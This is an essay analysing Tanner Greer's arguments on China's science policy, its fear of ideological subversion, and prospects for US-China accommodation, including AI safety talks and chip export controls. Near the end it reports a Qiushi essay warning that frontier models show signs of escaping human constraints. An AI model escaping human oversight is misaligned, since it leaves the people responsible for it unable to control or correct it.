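Greer said in 2024 that the theory was "not all about AI." When Chinese leaders spoke of the coming revolution, they listed AI alongside materials science, plant breeding, neuroscience, quantum computing, green energy and aerospace, and he found that Xi favoured none of these over the others. That may have been true of the speeches, but it understates AI's place in policy. ChinaTalk's debate *Is China racing to develop AGI?* notes that in 2017 the government set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. A year later Xi spoke of AI's "profound impact" on the economy and on international politics. The sceptic in the debate replies that Beijing wanted narrow tools at the time, such as facial recognition and industrial automation.

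AI has since moved up the list. DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) notes that the Five-Year Plan of 2026 is the first since the current kind of AI became popular. Its drafters distinguish artificial general intelligence, or AGI, from general-purpose large models. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that this distinction makes it harder to believe Beijing sees AI mainly as a source of economic growth. In July 2026 Xi gave the keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai and presented a new international AI organisation, which had 29 founding signatories according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). The list is still long, though. An article in the party journal Qiushi, summarized in Tracking People's Daily's *Deep Dive into Qiushi's Latest Edition*, explains the choice of six "future industries"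 and discusses technologies including nuclear fusion, hydrogen, quantum computing and humanoid robots.

Greer's own doubts about AI come from his view of economic growth. In his 2022 essay *Has Technological Progress Stalled?*, he defines economic activity as "energy put to human use." On this view, a true industrial revolution gives people new materials, new ways to move things or new sources of power, but better handling of information does not qualify. He therefore thought the computer revolution overrated. In 2024 he wrote that AI could match the Industrial Revolution only by unlocking advances in more basic fields such as energy or materials. His example was skyscrapers built with synthetic spider silk instead of steel.

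AI research in those fields was already under way when he wrote. Google DeepMind had used AI to control the plasma in an experimental fusion reactor in 2022, and in 2023 it predicted about 380,000 new stable crystals. But Greer's test is about what people build and burn, and a predicted crystal is still far from being a building material. The energy successes in his 2026 speech don't meet the test either, because he credits China's batteries and reactors to academic research and trained engineers, not to AI.

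He does not return to the question in that speech, where he says he has no time to discuss whether Beijing's bet will succeed. He mentions AI mainly as an analogy. He says that people who list the flaws of each new model miss the more important point, which is how much the models improve from one to the next. That view fits poorly with a doubt about AI that he formed in 2022 and has not publicly revised.

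### Whether self-reliance eases the conflict

Self-reliance is the party's goal of developing key technologies at home so that foreign governments cannot cut China off. That danger gets little attention in the 2019 essay, where the party itself decides how far to open China to the outside world. Since then Washington has been restricting China's access to technology, and Greer wrote in 2024 that the technology war had made science a far more urgent subject in Beijing. Hass (2026), in *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?*, a Brookings podcast, likewise finds that Chinese policymakers have reason to push harder for a fully self-reliant supply of chips.

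However, making chips at home does little to ease the conflict between science and stability, because liberal ideas might enter China with students returning from abroad, not with imported chips. To ease that conflict, China would have to need less contact with foreign people and research, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed.

Some of the evidence suggests that China does need less from abroad. By Greer's figures, it produced almost twice as many doctorates in science and engineering as the United States last year, and its laboratories now astonish foreign visitors. A student who can find the best equipment in Hangzhou has less reason to leave. Yet he also reports that Chinese students make up between a sixth and a fifth of America's graduates in these subjects. He cites a study of a Chinese programme that recruits promising young scientists, which found that those who returned to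 China became lead authors on 2.5 times as many papers as colleagues who stayed in the United States. These scientists are not typical, but the programme exists because the government values people who have trained abroad.

China is also changing the kind of scientific contact it has with other countries. A brief from the Quincy Institute, an American think tank, describes China's scientific cooperation abroad as genuine, but also as a tool of industrial policy and national security. The cooperation is especially important in poorer countries, where China sets up laboratories, training programmes and research networks. As host or founder, China has more say over the terms than it has at an American university. This may be the party's most promising way to have both science and stability, although it does not replace access to leading Western laboratories in fields where they are still ahead.

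In *Why Science Dominates China's Political Culture*, Greer's co-author Nancy Yu argues that China will not turn away from science despite Xi's return to orthodoxy. If she is right, the party will have to keep accepting some instability, which self-reliance can reduce but not eliminate. Greer's explanation of 2019 then implies that as fewer Chinese study in the West, the party should care less about what Chinese-language newspapers there print. This prediction can't be tested yet because too many Chinese students still go.

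## Whether a lasting accommodation with the United States is possible

At the end of his 2019 essay on science and stability, Greer doubted that Washington and Beijing could reach a lasting accommodation, in which each country accepts the other's system and position. He wrote that proposals to divide the Pacific into American and Chinese spheres of influence might work if the quarrel were geopolitical, but he suspected that the Chinese Communist Party was just as worried about ideas. He did not rule out reassuring the party, but he said that talk of "grand bargains" was pointless until somebody gave an honest account of what sacrifices that would require.

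Greer gave his own account a year later, in the first of his two Lowy essays. He argues that the party fears ideas more than American weapons or alliances. It also does not separate Western governments from the societies they govern, so it sees a critical historian or an exile group as part of a hostile campaign. Greer allows, with some sarcasm, that Western leaders might reassure the party by praising Leninism and excusing the camps in Xinjiang if they controlled speech at home as Beijing does. Because they don't, they would also have to let the party watch and intimidate Uighur, Tibetan and Taiwanese communities in Western countries, or silence its critics themselves.

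The conclusion follows if the party needs complete reassurance. Much of the case against Greer is that it could live with less.

### Ideas, weapons and Taiwan

Greer quotes Fu Ying, a former Chinese ambassador to Britain and Australia, who wrote that the United States "has never given up its intent to overthrow the socialist system." But the quote doesn't establish whether she considers American aircraft carriers or American NGOs the greater threat. Someone who holds her view could fear both, because either might help end party rule.

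Chinese officials clearly do worry about military force. In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Swaine (2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation that he helped to organise. The American team thought it was signalling restraint, while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. Xi also pressed Donald Trump on Taiwan at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Trump said afterwards that Xi "feels very strongly" about the island, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Beyond Taiwan, a Decent Peace at the Trump-Xi Summit*. But the simulation is skewed towards military threats because it was about a military crisis, just as Greer's use of Document No. 9 is skewed towards ideological ones. Taiwan is also hard to classify as a purely military concern, because Greer counts its popular movements against Beijing among the things that party leaders blame on foreign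 subversion.

Greer makes a more defensible claim in his second Lowy essay, *An ideological disarmament agreement?* He expects any compromise on security to come from "American exhaustion and retreat," and the quarrel over values would remain. He retells a story from Admiral Timothy Keating, who once commanded American forces in the Pacific. A senior Chinese naval officer suggested to Keating, half in jest, that the United States take everything east of Hawaii and China everything west of it. Greer thinks an American withdrawal on that scale is improbable but possible. Taiwan, Japan and Australia might suffer, but the United States would still have two oceans, a continent's resources and an enormous nuclear arsenal.

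In this version of the argument, ideology is the hardest conflict to settle, even if it is not the one the party fears most. Greer no longer needs a document that ranks ideas above missiles as a threat, but he does need ideological fear to be strong enough to wreck a settlement even after the American fleet has withdrawn. Nobody can know whether it is. The party's model of subversion is the color revolution, in which a foreign government backs the protesters. It might worry less about protesters if the United States had visibly lost interest in Asia.

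### Governments and their citizens

The party has some reason to blur the line between Western states and Western societies. The National Endowment for Democracy, which supports activists abroad, is formally private but gets its money from Congress. Beijing and Moscow see the officials, journalists, researchers and activists who work on democratization as what Greer calls a "color-revolution creation-complex." A few Americans would accept that description. In *EMERGENCY POD*, an interview with Schneider, Ottinger and Welch (2025), Greer said that Miles Yu considers democracy and human rights potential weapons against the party. Greer said that when the communists complain that these ideas erode their regime, someone like Yu would answer that this is great and that Americans should do it consciously.

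This makes the fear more reasonable but the problem more manageable, because a government can cut ties it created. Greer sketches how in his second essay. Washington would close the State Department's bureau for democracy and human rights, stop funding the Endowment, bar former officials from working for groups such as Human Rights Watch, and give up even rhetorical support for democratization abroad. Beijing would stop punishing foreigners for opinions they voice outside China. It would also dismantle the foreign-facing offices of the United Front Work Department, which cultivates and pressures people outside the party, and greatly reduce its spying on dissidents and Chinese communities overseas.

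The two essays are hard to reconcile. Under the disarmament agreement, historians, exiles and newspapers could go on saying whatever they liked. If the party cannot tell them apart from the American government, the agreement would fail even if both sides honoured every clause, because closing a bureau in Washington would not calm the party. If the agreement would calm it, then the party can distinguish state support from private speech, and the first essay exaggerates. The essays also differ on Chinese communities in the West, which good relations would harm in the first essay but leave safer than they are now in the second.

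Greer's stated doubts about the plan concern trust. A network of activists, opinion-makers and legislators forced human rights onto the agenda of American security officials, and he sees nothing to stop them from doing it again, so Beijing would have little reason to think a deal could survive an election. Americans have seen Beijing punish whole countries for crossing its ideological red lines once it had the economic leverage. He calls the problem "only very, very hard," and complains that those who favour compromise avoid it. His example is Lyle Goldstein's book *Meeting China Halfway*, which proposes bargains on trade, climate, Taiwan, North Korea and much else, but none on ideology.

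Washington has since carried out some of the American half of Greer's agreement on its own. In 2025 the Trump administration sharply cut the State Department's human rights bureau, and its 2026 budget proposal asked Congress to end funding for the National Endowment for Democracy. This is a poor test of the agreement, since Beijing gave nothing in return and knows that another president could reverse both steps. Still, the consensus in Washington turned out to be weaker than Greer thought in 2020, when he wrote that such changes would mean overturning forty years of it.

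Autocracies have lived with a foreign press they hated, even when foreign governments refused to silence their citizens. One reader of Greer's blog recalled that Russian and Prussian officials used to ask the British Foreign Office to silence a journalist or member of parliament, and that the British would answer that they had no press censorship. The reader meant this as a warning that accommodation would require censorship. I would draw nearly the opposite lesson, except that British newspapers reached few Prussians, while WeChat reaches almost every Chinese student abroad.

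Prussia's rulers faced a liberal revolution in 1848 and had as much cause as Xi to fear liberal ideas, yet they kept the peace with Britain from 1815 onward.

### What Beijing wants

Greer treats the party's fear as the obstacle to a settlement, while other scholars start from its aims. Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist, argued in Foreign Affairs in 2019 that Beijing wants a world safe for autocracy, in which other countries tolerate its system without having to copy it. She agrees with Greer that the party is insecure, but she thinks a government with defensive aims can coexist with democracies. The Atlantic's *Donald Trump's Nixon Moment That Wasn't* mentions her in connection with efforts to persuade Democrats to soften their position on China. Greer would presumably reply that a world safe for autocracy requires restrictions on liberal speech, including in Chinese communities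 in the West.

David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan argued in International Security in 2025 that China's aims are limited. If they are right, a negotiator could in principle list everything Beijing wants. But China could have limited territorial aims and still make very large demands about what foreigners may say, so their argument counts more against fears of Chinese conquest than against Greer's view.

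Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister, argues in Foreign Affairs' *World According to Xi* that under Xi ideology drives policy more often than the reverse, and that Xi believes history is "irreversibly on China's side." A leader who believes that has little reason to accept America's present position permanently, however safe he feels at home. Greer himself quotes Xi telling the party to prepare for a future in which it will hold "the dominant position." Reassurance can only address fear, so if Rudd is right, Greer's disarmament agreement would leave the larger obstacle in place.

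### Whether American pressure feeds the fear

The Strategist's *The 'regime security dilemma' in US–China relations* describes how the two sides can alarm each other without meaning to. In an ordinary security dilemma, one state arms to defend itself and frightens its neighbour into arming too. In a regime security dilemma, an American commitment to internet freedom looks to the party like an attack on its rule. The party defends itself in ways that threaten democracies, and Americans grow more hostile. The party's fear goes back to Mao, so pressure cannot have created it, but pressure can worsen it and restraint might ease it. Restraint would have a limited effect, because on the same account American principles alarm the party even when no official is acting on them.

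American restraint also depends on who is in office. For the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Obscurity By Design* (2025), Greer interviewed more than thirty congressional aides, officials and others around Trump. Those he calls Prioritizers think the United States is too weak to force China into submission and want a stable détente. Those he calls Crusaders blame Chinese belligerence on communism and think permanent compromise is impossible. He found that interviewees' views on détente depended more on how strong they thought America was than on what they thought of China. Hardly any of them mentioned unprompted how Beijing might respond. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably doubt a settlement with such people even if he did not fear color revolutions.

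### Calm without a settlement

Ideological enemies can still sign limited agreements. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their long-range missiles, though each thought the other's system illegitimate. Satellites let each side count the other's launchers, so neither had to rely on trust. In 1975 they and other governments signed the Helsinki Final Act, which was closer to an accommodation because it accepted Europe's borders, as Moscow wanted, and included promises on human rights. Soviet dissidents promptly formed groups to monitor those promises. Greer expects a broad settlement between China and the United States to run into the same kind of trouble.

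Greer's work on technology suggests why Beijing might prefer a limited accommodation. In 2024, discussing the debate over whether China would be ready for war by 2027, he wrote that China will not know for years whether it is leading the techno-scientific revolution, and that its plan "succeeds most readily if those are years of peace." He called this perhaps the most important conclusion he had left out of the Foreign Policy essay. The conclusion depends on China's leaders thinking like the intelligence analysts he was reading. Even if peace would help the plan, leaders who thought they were losing Taiwan might fight anyway.

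In April 2025 Greer guessed that Beijing would pose as the calm, stable power while Washington looked erratic. He also guessed that it would not speed up its plans for Taiwan unless provoked, because it would think time was on its side. *Strategic Stability and the Rebuilding of Xi's Military* (Nye and Sun, 2026) adds that this may be an awkward moment for Beijing to have its forces tested.

A pause suits these needs better than a settlement. Neither side has to give up a belief, and the party can accept a pause while still thinking that Washington wants to overthrow it. If China grows stronger in the meantime, it can bargain on better terms later.

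The May 2026 summit looks like such a pause. Trump and Xi endorsed a "constructive relationship of strategic stability," but *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu 2026) compared the two governments' accounts and found that they meant different things by the phrase. The White House publicized aircraft and farm sales and understandings on rare earths, Iran and North Korea. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, spoke of respect for each side's "core interests and major concerns," which The Atlantic interprets as a request that Washington limit its competitive measures. Rush Doshi, Greer's colleague at CFR, thinks Xi wants to secure a favourable truce that will outlast Trump.

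Earlier slogans of this kind did not last. In 1997 Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin announced a "constructive strategic partnership," and Beijing soon sent a delegation to the United States to find out what it meant. The delegation's interpreter recalls in ChinaFile's *We Can Live with China (But Drop 'Constructive Strategic Stability')* that after a week of travelling with the group, nobody had reached a conclusion about the phrase's meaning.

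The summit does not show that ideology prevents further accommodation. In NCAFP's *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026), written before the leaders met, Amanda Hsiao of the consultancy Eurasia Group attributes an existing "tactical truce" to the economic pain that each government had learned the other could inflict. Her explanation does not rely on subversion. FDD (2026), a hawkish American think tank, describes the relationship after the summit as "stability without settlement" and warns that Beijing gains if the pause slows American efforts to reduce dependence on China.

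### AI as a test

Greer does not appear to have published a view on AI safety talks or chip export controls. *Obscurity By Design* lists chip controls and the stakes of the AI race among the disputes that divide Trump's supporters, but he takes no side. Any conclusion about AI drawn from his premises is therefore an inference.

One inference is that the two governments should find it easier to agree about dangerous AI than about values, because the party can fear an AI accident without trusting American intentions. ChinaTalk's *Prestige on the Cheap* reports that the American side brought a proposal for an AI safety dialogue to the summit. In November 2026 Qiushi published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay deserves attention under Greer's method because it appeared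 in an authoritative party journal and describes a danger that the West did not plan. But Greer looks for recurring phrases, and a single essay is not enough to establish a pattern.

Fu Ying's career also suggests that suspicion does not prevent talks. After leaving the foreign ministry, she founded a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, which held unofficial discussions with the Brookings Institution on AI and war. In February 2025 she spoke about AI safety at an event in Paris. Neither was a government negotiation, and she holds no post that would let her commit the Chinese government to anything.

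An opinion piece, RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026), proposes the missile agreements of the 1970s as a model for military AI. The comparison is weak on verification, because satellites can be used to count missile silos but not to determine what an AI model can do. Checking that might require foreign inspectors inside Chinese data centres, and the Chinese Communist Party would probably resist them because it fears infiltration. Stokes and Remler (2026), of the Center for a New American Security, argue more modestly that talking about military AI could in itself help keep the peace.

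Private AI companies raise a different difficulty. During the summit, the American developer Anthropic published *2028* (2026), which calls it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of authoritarian governments like the Chinese Communist Party. If Greer is right about how the party sees Western societies, officials in Beijing will take this as a statement of American policy. They might do so even if he is wrong, because many American officials say much the same thing.

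Washington can bargain over chips, which bear on the Party's fear of falling behind, because it controls export licences in a way it does not control speech. But its promises have been unsteady. In December 2025 Trump announced that his administration would license sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, as Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* recounts. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies, including those overseas. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) had already asked what end state the controls were supposed to reach. It also noted that Beijing can restrict imports of American chips to help its own manufacturers, so Beijing may not offer much in return for a concession.

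*The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Sun, 2026) argues that tighter controls strengthen China's drive for AI by deepening the dependence that motivates it. *Why Export Controls Work* (FDD, 2025) argues that self-reliance was party doctrine long before the controls. Both can be true, since the controls could make an existing goal more urgent.

Greer's inference about peace assumes that time favours China's technology plan. If the controls convinced Xi that a shortage of chips was about to leave China permanently behind in AI, he would find a few more years of calm much less attractive.
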